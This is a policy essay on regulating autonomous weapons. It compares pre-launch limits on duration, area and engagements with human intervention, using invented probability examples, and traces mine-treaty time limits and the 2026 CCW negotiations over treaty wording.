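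An invented example shows how quickly this can matter. A commander checks a valley and finds no civilians. After that, civilians enter at random, at an average rate of 0.5 arrivals an hour. The chance that at least one arrival has occurred is 1 − e^(−rate × time):

| Time since the check | Chance of at least one arrival |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% |
| 40 minutes | 28% |
| 1 hour | 39% |
| 6 hours | 95% |

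A strike after 10 minutes rests on fairly good information. After 6 hours, the commander should assume that somebody has entered the valley.

But that person may have left. Suppose every visitor drives through in exactly 15 minutes. Somebody is then in the valley only if someone arrived in the last 15 minutes. The chance of this is 8% after 10 minutes, reaches about 12% after 15, and stays there however long the munition searches. If the visitors are refugees who set up camp, the chance that somebody is in the valley rises to 95%.

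So it matters what the commander judged. A commander who relied on a photograph of an empty valley will soon be badly informed. One who had studied the traffic for a week could have allowed for a 12% chance from the beginning, and would still be right six hours later. Knowledge of a pattern stays accurate for longer than a single observation, and governments that favour prior judgement could emphasise this more than they did in September.

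War disrupts traffic patterns. If shelling closes the main road and diverts its traffic through the valley, arrivals might rise to 5 an hour, and the chance that somebody is there at a given moment to 71%. Last week's study would not show this. Even an accurate forecast gives only the odds. If the crew looked at the target just before the dive, they would see whether this strike is one of the 12 in 100 with civilians present.

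### Limits as a substitute for intervention

If nobody will be able to reassess the situation after launch, people can restrict beforehand what the weapon may do. *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes three main ways to control an autonomous weapon: through its parameters, the environment where it is used, and human interaction with it during use. Commanders can arrange the first two before launch.

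Under the December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states should ensure that those responsible for a weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting "the scale of the operation". This covers the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. A separate measure in the draft would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

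Each limit addresses a different danger. Restricting a munition to artillery targets should keep it from attacking a bus, but it could still strike a gun with a bus beside it. Limiting how long the munition may search leaves less time for the bus to arrive. If the commander in the example will accept at most a 5% chance of an arrival, the munition may search for about 6 minutes. In a quieter valley, with 0.05 arrivals an hour, it may search for about an hour.

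A smaller area helps in the same way, because fewer people will enter it. If arrivals are spread evenly and the munition searches only a fifth of the valley, the chance that someone enters that part within an hour is about 10%, compared with 39% for the whole valley.

The number of engagements matters even if the duration stays the same. In the earlier example of visitors who drive through in 15 minutes, if a strike would endanger any visitor present, an armed drone that strikes once has a 12% chance of endangering somebody. If it strikes six times, with long enough gaps for the traffic to change, the chance that at least one strike endangers somebody is about 53%.

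Limits can compare surprisingly well with intervention. Suppose a radio link allows a crew to respond properly to nine arrivals out of ten. The table gives the chance of at least one arrival to which nobody responds:

| Length of operation | No link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% | Just under 1% |
| 6 hours | 95% | 26% |

On these figures, the short operation without a link is safer than the long one with a good link. An enemy also can't jam a clock on board the munition, and the clock doesn't depend on an operator staying attentive. But the safest operation is short and has a link, so a rule that lets militaries choose either safeguard provides considerably less protection than one that requires both.

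A time limit also works only if somebody looks again before the next launch. A commander could send a new munition into the valley every 10 minutes for 6 hours, and each would comply with a 10-minute limit. But if the commander relied on the first photograph throughout, the information behind the last launch would be as outdated as if a single munition had been searching the whole time.

#### Who may change the limits

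These controls don't help if the weapon can alter its own limits. The December draft therefore included a measure to prevent a weapon from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. By September the Chair's version allowed such changes if a human made or authorized them.

Israel thought this was too strict, because a lawful system might update itself within constraints people had set in advance. It wanted to forbid only modifications that would violate IHL. China worried that the measure might imply constant human control. Belgium worried that the measure was too weak, because "a human" could be someone working for the manufacturer who approves a change the weapon proposes. It wanted to specify a human operating the system.

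Belgium's amendment makes sense if the limits are meant to preserve the commander's judgement, because an employee of the manufacturer may understand the software perfectly but know nothing about the valley. Israel's wording creates a bigger gap, because a munition could extend its own search from 40 minutes to 6 hours, provided that the result was lawful, even though the commander had considered only the first 40 minutes. Türkiye took a sensible middle position in its statement before the adoption, recorded in the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It understood the measure to permit autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had already authorized.

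### The Red Cross's position

The ICRC holds that IHL requires control over a weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, and not necessarily direct control over the weapon. This is why limits can count as control. A person can have one kind of control with little of the other. Someone steering a drone over a town controls the drone directly, but has little control over whom the blast kills if the drone carries a very large bomb. A ship's crew may have no time to direct each shot from an automatic gun and still know that its shells can hit only missiles over an empty sea.

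To achieve this control, the ICRC proposed that states first rule out the weapons that make control and judgement hardest, then restrict the rest, with the GGE's measures as a minimum. In its view, a human provides the judgement by assessing legal obligations within a responsible chain of command, while the limits on use, the restriction on changing the mission and the ability to deactivate the weapon provide the control.

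It opposed making any of these optional, partly because they were already so general. The limits clause sets no thresholds for duration or area, so each military can choose figures that suit the weapon and the place. The invented valleys show why this is useful, since the same 5% risk allowed a 6-minute search in one and an hour in the other. But a military could also permit a month-long search of an entire province and say that it had limited both area and duration. The GGE's separate ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit might cover that case, but it would be harder to apply to a search that ran, say, two hours too long.

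The ICRC has never presented limits as a complete replacement for intervention. In May 2021, it called for new binding rules that would limit targets, duration, area and scale, and also require human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. That call recommended new law, so it is compatible with the ICRC's September 2026 statement, which described existing law. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC still maintained that a future treaty needs specific restrictions in addition to existing IHL. A government can fairly cite the ICRC for the view that existing law does not always require direct control, but not for the view that a treaty should leave out intervention.

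### The dispute over the limits clause

Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep a set of limits, including one on the number of engagements, which the Chair had removed in his August suggestions. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered this limit, but wanted guidance as concrete as possible. Nigeria called the limit an important operational safeguard and thought deleting it would weaken a carefully balanced package. The ICRC also wanted it back, and said that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had asked for the same.

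Denmark welcomed the deletion, according to the United Nations transcript, but did not explain why. Air defence is one possible reason. If a ship's gun may engage only three targets and four missiles arrive, the fourth could sink the ship. Norway's reauthorization idea would let the crew permit more shots, but a crew with seconds to respond may approve them without thinking. Drafters could avoid both problems by exempting weapons that fire only at incoming munitions, or by letting the crew set a high limit for them. Neither problem justifies dropping the limit for a drone that hunts vehicles, because a pause between strikes gives somebody a chance to look again.

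China objected to much more of the clause. It found the references to scale, duration and area "quite limiting" and wanted to keep only the reference to types of targets. It argued that the legality of an attack depends on principles such as distinction, that the ways of satisfying them differ between battlefields, and that no list of measures can be exhaustive.

China is right that a time limit doesn't make an attack lawful, but the limit it wanted to keep does little to protect bystanders. A gun remains just as much a military target over time, while the chance that a civilian has arrived rises from 8% after 10 minutes to 95% after 6 hours. China's version of the clause would not mention time or area, the two things a commander could most easily restrict to reduce that risk.

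The United States was willing to keep scale, duration and area, but left out the number of engagements. It wanted the clause to cover directing the weapon's effects against military objectives as well as limiting harm to civilians. It also proposed adding the word "adjusting", because the right precaution is sometimes to attack at a different time or place. This addition is useful because, if traffic through the valley at three in the morning is a tenth of the daytime rate, waiting until then reduces the expected number of arrivals as much as cutting the search time by 90%. The United Arab Emirates also supported the listed limits, but did not want them treated as rigid criteria.

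Like the deactivation clause, the limits clause probably survived in some form, since Human Rights Watch did not mention limits on use when it criticized the final deletions. The measure on mission parameters was third in the list in the Chair's August version, but Türkiye's statement on 4 September places it fourth. The added item may be the separate assessment of expected effects that the United States had requested. These accounts do not show whether the clause again covered the number of engagements, or whether it still covered both duration and area.

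## Fixed time limits in the law on mines

The GGE's limits clause contains no figures, but treaties on mines have included numerical time limits since 1907. Like an autonomous weapon, a mine attacks without anyone choosing the victim at that moment. It may also stay active long after the people who laid it have left. States have therefore specified, in hours or days, how soon certain mines must become harmless.

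### One hour for drifting mines

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, forbids laying unanchored mines unless they are built to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines have no such limit, but they must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

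A drifting mine may operate for at most an hour after a person stops controlling it. The hour may start later than when the mine enters the water, because a person may control the mine for any length of time. The limit makes sense because the current may carry the mine away from the enemy and towards neutral ships.

A one-hour limit would not suit every weapon. In the earlier example, a jammer cut a munition's link 15 minutes before the munition dived at a gun with a bus beside it. The munition would have met the limit with 45 minutes to spare.

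According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, a study of the treaty's history, the convention has not been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law. The convention effectively excludes modern influence mines, which detect a ship without touching it. A time limit written for one mechanism may therefore not suit later weapons that work differently.

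### Thirty and 120 days for anti-personnel mines

The CCW's parties adopted much more detailed limits on 3 May 1996, in a revised *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, known as Amended Protocol II. The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register.

The figures are in a technical annex. They apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter, which the protocol calls "remotely delivered", and to those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked areas. Each mine needs a mechanism that destroys it and a backup that deactivates it, for instance a battery that runs out. Designers must meet two standards:

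- No more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days of emplacement.
- No more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days, counting the effect of both mechanisms.

Suppose an army scatters 1,000 such mines. All of them may be live for most of the first month. Up to 100 may remain after 30 days, and one after 120. If 100 do remain, the backup has to disable 99 of them, but if the main mechanism leaves only 10, the backup has to disable 9. A better main mechanism can therefore compensate for a weaker backup.

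The limit of one in 1,000 applies to the design of the mines, so an individual minefield can exceed it. If each mine has exactly that chance of still working after 120 days, and the mines fail independently, the chance that at least one mine in a field of 1,000 is still live is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance that two or more are live is about 26%.

The annex also does not reduce the danger in the first month. If all 1,000 mines stay live for 30 days and 100 of them stay live for another 90, the total is 39,000 mine-days. About 77% of those fall within the first 30 days, when the whole minefield may lawfully be active.

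#### Supervision instead of a clock

Under the law, human supervision can replace the time limit for anti-personnel mines laid by hand. An army may use long-lived mines of this kind if it marks the area, keeps civilians out with fencing or other protection, and has military personnel monitor it. It must clear the mines before abandoning the area, unless another state's forces take over these duties.

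Another rule combines the two. Mines that throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees may go without the marking and fencing for up to 72 hours, but only if the unit that placed them is right beside them and personnel monitor the area to keep civilians out.

The weakness of relying on supervision is that an enemy can end it. If an enemy drives an army out of an area and the army can no longer guard and clear the mines there, the protocol excuses it from doing so. But the mines stay live and may have no timer. The Hague rule handles this better because its time limit begins when control is lost.

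### Why anti-vehicle mines got no figures

Article 6(3) of Amended Protocol II covers remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel mines, mainly anti-vehicle mines. It prohibits using them unless, "to the extent feasible", they have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup. Self-neutralization makes a mine inoperable without blowing it up. The backup must be designed so that the mine stops functioning when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was placed. The United States adapted this wording in 2026 for its proposal on deactivating autonomous weapons.

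The article sets no number of days and no failure rate. When the conference adopted it, China said that in its view the paragraph did not prohibit scattered anti-vehicle mines without an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996). This interpretation is generous, because the text does prohibit such mines where the mechanisms are feasible. But a government that considers the mechanisms too expensive or too difficult to build could still use mines without them by saying that they are not feasible.

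The United States had wanted a firmer rule. Michael Matheson, its representative at the talks, described its proposals in *International Law and Anti-Personnel Land Mines* after the first session, in Vienna in 1995. They would have required self-destruction and backup deactivation on all remotely delivered mines, but he gave maximum lifetimes, of 30 and 120 days, only for anti-personnel mines. The American plan, at least, had no time limit for anti-vehicle mines that the negotiators could bargain away. They instead weakened an unconditional duty by adding "to the extent feasible".

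At the Vienna talks, Russia, China and Pakistan refused the requirements on self-destruction and self-deactivation. Matheson thought they had stocks of non-compliant mines or might want to acquire some. The conference's president then visited Beijing, New Delhi, Moscow and Washington to consult military leaders. When the talks resumed in January 1996, he reported that deactivation mechanisms were still a major obstacle (United Nations, *Resumed Session of Review Conference on Conventional Weapons to Focus on Technical Considerations of Land-Mines*, 1996).

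The delegations also bargained over the time limits. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that China wanted 25 years to meet the new standards and wanted to allow mines that stayed lethal for up to five years, about 15 times the eventual 120-day limit. Other countries wanted compliance within ten years. China did not get the five-year limit, but states could postpone compliance for older anti-personnel mines until as late as December 2007, nine years after the protocol entered into force. President Clinton told the Senate that the transition periods were longer than the United States thought necessary (U.S. Senate, *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention*, 1997).

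Matheson's *Filling the Gaps in the Conventional Weapons Convention* (2001) gives the fullest explanation of why the two kinds of mine were treated differently. The case for a strict rule was weaker for anti-vehicle mines because people do not normally set them off by stepping on them, which makes them less dangerous to civilians. Militaries also resisted such a rule more strongly because they consider these mines very important and have been wary of any technical restrictions on them.

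One negotiator wrote that Russia and China eventually accepted that the limits on anti-personnel mines were militarily tolerable and that the cost of converting or replacing their stocks was reasonable. They also faced a political penalty for refusing. US forces had already adopted similar limits, partly because long-lived mines endangered their own troops. He was arguing for stricter rules on anti-vehicle mines when he wrote this, but his account fits the positions that delegations took at the time.

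### The failed talks of 2006

The United States and Denmark proposed a protocol on anti-vehicle mines in 2001, and 29 other countries joined them as sponsors. By 2006 the two most controversial issues were whether standard equipment could detect the mines and how long the mines could stay active. The Brazilian coordinator of the talks could not find a consensus on either, so he offered three ways to handle them, set out in the United Nations' *Report on the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006):

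| Option | Legal force | Limit on active life |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | Binding on every party | End of the mine's military purpose |
| Optional annex | Binding on states that accept it | 45 days, with at most 10% failing; 120 days, with at most one in 1,000 still working |
| Best practices | Voluntary | The same figures, but each state assesses reliability itself |

The option that would have bound every party gave the figures only as voluntary guidance. It was still stricter than Article 6(3) because it required the mechanisms on all remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, without the qualifier "to the extent feasible". States could have postponed compliance for up to 12 years.

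The talks failed in November 2006. Belarus, China, Cuba, Pakistan and Russia opposed the proposed protocol, according to Boese's *Cluster Munition, Anti-Vehicle Mine Limits Sought*. Pakistan insisted it needed long-lasting and undetectable mines for its security. China cited the cost and technical difficulty of changing its mines. Russia argued that nobody had shown anti-vehicle mines posed a serious humanitarian threat.

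Limits on active life contributed to the failure, since Pakistan and China objected to them, but the specific figures probably mattered little. Changing 45 days to 60 would not have met their objections, or that of Russia, which saw no need for new rules at all. The coordinator's binding option also failed, although it did not make any figure compulsory. The sponsors had already compromised on detectability by allowing undetectable mines inside marked areas, as Boese reported in *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters*, but this had not been enough either.

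Pakistan's delegate denied that a few reluctant countries were to blame. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008), he told the closing session that the proposals did not balance security and humanitarian concerns. He added that in Pakistan's experience, humanitarian clearance did not require mines to be detectable or to disable themselves.

Australia, Denmark, the United States and 22 other countries instead declared voluntarily that, as national policy, they intended to use anti-vehicle mines outside marked areas only if the mines met the 45-day and 120-day standards (*Declaración sobre las minas antivehículo*, 2006, Spanish text). Many governments therefore accepted the figures, but several of those whose mines a binding rule would have affected most did not.

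### Would numbers work for autonomous weapons?

The best argument for a fixed time limit is that engineers can test a mine's active life before anyone uses it. A timer set for 30 days should run for 30 days however many vehicles pass. If a manufacturer tests 29 mines and all of them destroy themselves on time, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such mines will fail to do so. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

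Tests on this scale are possible. *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank opposed to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, cites proving-ground tests of about 67,000 "smart" mines. But other governments may have to trust the results. In January 1996 the ICRC complained that the conference had not discussed how states would demonstrate reliability (ICRC, *Review Conference of the States Parties to the 1980 Convention on Prohibitions*, 1996). The 2006 draft left each state to assess reliability itself.

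Engineers could test a limit on an autonomous munition's operating time much the same way. If a treaty required the munition to disable itself after 40 minutes, they could check that its clock and shutdown mechanism worked, even without a radio link.

The time a person needs to decide depends on the engagement, as with the ship's gun facing one missile or three. A treaty that set a single figure for every engagement would have to ignore what the operator was judging. Fixed time limits are therefore much better suited to restricting how long a weapon may run than to setting how long a person must have to think.

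Even a reliable timer only ensures that the weapon stops at the set time, which may be too late. No single limit would suit both of the valleys described earlier, because the risk that civilians will arrive during an hour's search is 5% in the quieter valley and 39% in the busier one.

Article 36 made a related criticism of limits on mines in *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012). Such limits fully protect civilians only if no civilians enter the area while the mines are live, and usually nobody can guarantee that. Article 36 feared that if states applied the same approach to other weapons, they might accept mobile systems that struck military and civilian vehicles at random, as long as someone had judged the whole deployment proportionate. A person would then not need to be involved in each attack.

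Armies may also use more weapons when each one has a fixed time limit. The ICRC warned in 1996 that armies might scatter self-destructing mines in large quantities, without mapping or fencing, because they considered such mines safe. If one in 1,000 mines still works after 120 days, an army that lays 1,000 leaves about one working, while an army that lays 50,000 leaves about 50. A limit on each munition's flight time would have the same gap if a commander could launch hundreds of munitions.

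These are good reasons not to rely on a number alone, but a number could still work as an outer limit. Suppose a treaty let unsupervised munitions search for vehicles for at most two hours, and required commanders to set a shorter limit where needed to protect civilians. The two-hour limit would do little to protect the bus in the valley, but it would rule out the month-long search of a province that the GGE's limits clause might permit. An investigator could also check whether the limit was followed without knowing what the commander had expected.

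The same limit would make little sense for a ship's gun that its crew supervises for days. Drafters could exempt weapons while they are supervised, as Amended Protocol II exempts guarded minefields, and start the time limit when supervision ends, as the Hague Convention does. They would need a separate limit for each kind of weapon. They would also have to define supervision carefully, or a military could avoid the limit by assigning one operator to watch a hundred munitions.

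## Whether looser wording makes agreement easier

Diplomats often assume that governments will agree more easily on a vague rule than on a precise one. Critics reply that vagueness only postpones the dispute until someone has to apply the rule. Wording may also matter less than either side thinks, because some governments reject binding rules on autonomous weapons however they are worded. The 2006 mine talks fit this last explanation, since even the binding option without compulsory figures failed, but they are only one case and concerned a different weapon.

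### Vague, weak and non-binding

A rule can be loose in several ways. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues describe international agreements along three dimensions. *Obligation* is how firmly an agreement binds states. *Precision* is how clearly it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. *Delegation* is how much power states give courts or other third parties to interpret it. Negotiators can lower any of these without changing the others, so a government that dislikes a precise text may accept it if it is not binding.

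Precision also differs from strictness. A rule that no munition may search for more than two months would be precise but very lenient. Austria's demand that humans "must always remain in control" sounds strict but leaves "control" undefined. The American phrase "to the extent feasible" makes a rule both less strict and less precise, because it excuses some failures and someone must judge which ones.

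Lawyers make a similar distinction between *rules*, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, and *standards*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes them by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone drives, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, which makes a rule the better choice where the same situation keeps recurring. This would favour a rule for a ship's gun, which repeatedly faces the same kind of target, and a standard for an unusual attack in a town. But Kaplow's analysis assumes that somebody eventually applies the standard, and courts never examine most attacks in war, so militaries largely decide for themselves what a standard means.

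A small bargaining example with invented payoffs helps compare the competing explanations. Three governments are considering a treaty that requires "sufficient time", which could mean that an operator must have time to examine each target (the strict reading) or that planning time before launch is enough (the lenient reading).

| | If the strict reading prevails | If the lenient reading prevails |
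|---|---|---|
| Government A | +10 | +2 |
| Government B | −6 | +1 |
| Government C | −3 | −3 |

If the treaty spells out the strict reading, B refuses to sign. If it leaves the question open, A may think the strict reading has a 60% chance of prevailing and expect a gain of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. B may put the chance at only 10% and expect a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3. Both sign, although at least one of them is wrong about the odds. If the true chance is above one in seven, B should expect a loss from signing.

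Vague wording can therefore produce an agreement by postponing a dispute, so the two claims are compatible. The more important question is whether the agreement is worth having in the meantime. If no court ever chooses between the readings, B will follow the lenient one, and A will get much less than it expected. C loses under either reading because it does not want a treaty at all, and only a non-binding text might satisfy it.

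James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) suggests that the longer governments expect an agreement to last, the more they gain by holding out for better terms. By that reasoning, delegations would argue harder over the word "timely" in a binding treaty than in guidelines they can revise in three years.

### What states do with flexible wording

In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram studied what happens after governments agree. The effect of flexible wording is hard to isolate because negotiators usually reserve it for provisions that governments dislike. If states later neglect those provisions, either the wording or the dislike could be the cause.

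Linos and Pegram therefore chose the Paris Principles of 1991, which governments had almost no opportunity to dilute. The Principles are non-binding guidelines for national human rights institutions, such as commissions and ombudsmen. Under them, an institution "shall" have competence to promote and protect human rights, but only "may" have authority to hear complaints. Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions in 107 countries had, and added case studies.

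Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm provisions closely, although none was binding. Authoritarian states ignored the flexible provisions or reduced their efforts on them. Linos and Pegram conclude that wording a task flexibly may be no different from leaving it out.

If the same holds for weapons, phrases such as "as needed" and "where appropriate" would have the least effect on the militaries that most need restraining. The result is also somewhat encouraging for supporters of strict timing who cannot get a treaty, because a firmly worded declaration might influence governments more than its legal status suggests.

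There are good reasons to be cautious about applying this to war, though. Anyone can read a statute to see whether an ombudsman may hear complaints, but few outsiders can find out how long an operator had to stop a munition. Governments also have a reason to follow the Paris Principles because an international committee grades human rights institutions against them, and no such committee exists for autonomous weapons. The study is strongest as evidence against the common hope among negotiators that states will make at least some effort to meet a vaguely worded duty.

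### Scholars on "meaningful human control"

"Meaningful human control," the most famous vague phrase in the Geneva talks, has had both defenders and critics. Rebecca Crootof, in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), observes that the phrase gained broad support although nobody agreed on what it required. She sees benefits in keeping some of that imprecision, because governments are seeking consensus on a technology that is still changing. But she wants existing humanitarian law to set a minimum standard, so that no government can interpret the phrase in a way that weakens the protection civilians already have.

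Crootof's floor would rule out a reading under which human approval excuses an indiscriminate attack. But it would leave open the timing question of whether a commander's judgement before launch is enough, because Norway and Israel disagree about what existing law requires on that point.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define the term in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They proposed that operators make informed, conscious decisions with enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that militaries test the weapons and train the people who use them. They included no separate condition on aborting an attack, although ICRAC had said the year before that humans must be able to abort one quickly. A government could therefore endorse "meaningful human control" in good faith and still reject ICRAC's version of it.

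In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof criticizes delegates for arguing about the phrase without looking closely enough at how militaries select and attack targets. Many people share that work, and a pilot may already depend on decisions that planners and analysts made hours earlier. If she is right, a better adjective would not help much. Drafters would need to specify who must be able to do what, and by when.

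The phrase kept a large group of governments together for years, but they did not get a treaty. They then replaced it with softer language, and the United States and Israel asked for further changes. This counts against the idea that vagueness alone wins over opponents, although opponents may also have distrusted the original phrase because campaigners had promoted it.

### The text that every party accepted in September

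The GGE's report of September 2026 is the best evidence that softer wording makes agreement easier. On the last day of the session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that resistance from the US and Russia had put an agreement in doubt. By the next morning, all the parties had accepted a text with much of the disputed language removed or softened.

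InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post investigation, describes how this happened. American and Russian delegates proposed numerous changes over about 15 hours in a closed meeting. They secured the removal of the references to predictability, reliability and ethics, and of a provision for people to check AI-identified targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the same investigation, also highlights this last deletion. The provision bears on timing because it would have placed a human check between the machine's choice of target and the attack.

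The clause on switching weapons off became looser too. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report on the November conference, the adopted measures say that states should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, suitably limit the scale, target types, duration and area of operations, and be able to deactivate or neutralize the weapons as far as possible. "As far as possible" is close to the American "to the extent feasible", and the report's summary contains nothing like "timely", so the American test has probably replaced the earlier one.

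Factors other than the softer wording may have helped produce the agreement. The elements are not binding, so a government risked little by accepting them. Governments that wanted a treaty also expected to return to the subject in November. Stamina and staffing may have mattered too. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as the others, and InternetUA reports that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Some of them may have accepted wording they would have opposed if they'd had more time.

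There is a stronger case that looser wording postpones disagreement. At the preparatory meeting a week later, the United States said that the group had lacked time to agree on how existing IHL rules apply to these weapons, according to the United Nations transcript. France wanted more work on limiting how a system may change its own mission parameters. Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central and wanted them to remain under consideration. When the parties met in November, they asked the experts to examine how existing IHL applies, the same question that had started the argument over judgement after launch.

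### How the November mandate lost its verbs

The Review Conference of 16 to 20 November had to decide what the GGE would do next. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the subject, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported. It competed with a faster plan from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, and a slower one from the United States. 日本時事新聞 compares them with the result:

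| Mandate | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of unspecified nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The adopted mandate has Schialer's deadline and the American number of days. Governments could compromise on these precise figures fairly easily, because there is always a number between two others. They had no such middle option on whether to start negotiating a treaty, so they used vague wording. Precision can therefore make agreement easier when the dispute is about an amount.

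Schialer's proposal had majority support early in the week, according to Løvold, who favours a treaty. His account of the last two days shows delegates loosening it step by step:

1. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon, delegates considered negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
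3. That night it became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same without the presumption.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

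A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that governments that wanted a treaty made these concessions because they feared leaving with nothing. Stanciuc (2026) reports the remark in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* and says the deal was announced at 4.30 a.m.

The 2 a.m. proposal no longer committed anyone to a binding treaty, yet Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Changing a verb and cutting four words secured agreement only after the majority had given up nearly everything it wanted. Russia accepted the looser wording only once the mandate required no treaty, restrictions or negotiation.

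#### The exact terms

The GGE must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without prejudging its nature. It must set out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to LAWS and specify how states implement them. 日本時事新聞, citing the conference's final document, reports that the experts will consider how existing IHL applies, which measures would help states implement it, and whether states need to codify and develop the law. The experts will then recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. They meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027.

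This mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate, which required only elements of an instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Both reactions are fair, because the experts now have to write a document, but any single government can still block the recommendation that would make it a treaty.

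### Why Russia and the United States objected

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and thought these weapons could considerably reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent. It wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion and wanted states to choose the "specific forms and methods" of human control themselves (United Nations transcript). Jurist reports that Russia relied on its 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

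On that view, any common timing rule is a problem. A duty to be able to stop a weapon "at all times" would prescribe a form of control. "Sufficient time" would leave more to each military's judgment, but it would still add a restriction if it required anything beyond existing law. Looser wording would therefore satisfy Russia only if it imposed no new constraint.

Russia also obstructed matters that had nothing to do with control. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and Stanciuc reports that they worked informally to get around Russia's veto. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia was deliberately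 filibustering, whereas the American delegates were looking for a consensus. These accounts come from Russia's opponents in the room, but a disagreement over the wording of human control would not easily explain a dispute about observers.

In a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 describes, the United States gave more detailed reasons. It argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and could follow it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if militaries use them properly, and that nobody had shown that the weapons need new legal limits. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

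The argument about revision has some merit, since a treaty that named today's software would become outdated. It is weaker against a treaty that specifies what people must be able to do. For example, a duty to be able to stop an attack before it harms civilians would not need rewriting for each new sensor. Governments can also write treaties that make some details easier to amend.

In September, the United States asked for further explanation of how the rules apply and of "what specific measures states should implement", and it suggested subgroups on legal and technical questions. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, it was willing to increase precision while keeping obligation low. This is the opposite of what we would expect if vaguer wording made agreement easier, so a negotiator who offers the United States a vaguer treaty may be offering the wrong concession.

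According to these reports, delegates argued in November about a protocol, negotiations, prohibitions and dates, with no mention of a dispute over "timely" or "throughout the operation". This is fairly strong evidence that the wording on timing did not stop the mandate, but it is not conclusive. A government that expects strict rules on control may refuse to negotiate in order to avoid them, and Russia's reported objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" is consistent with that possibility.

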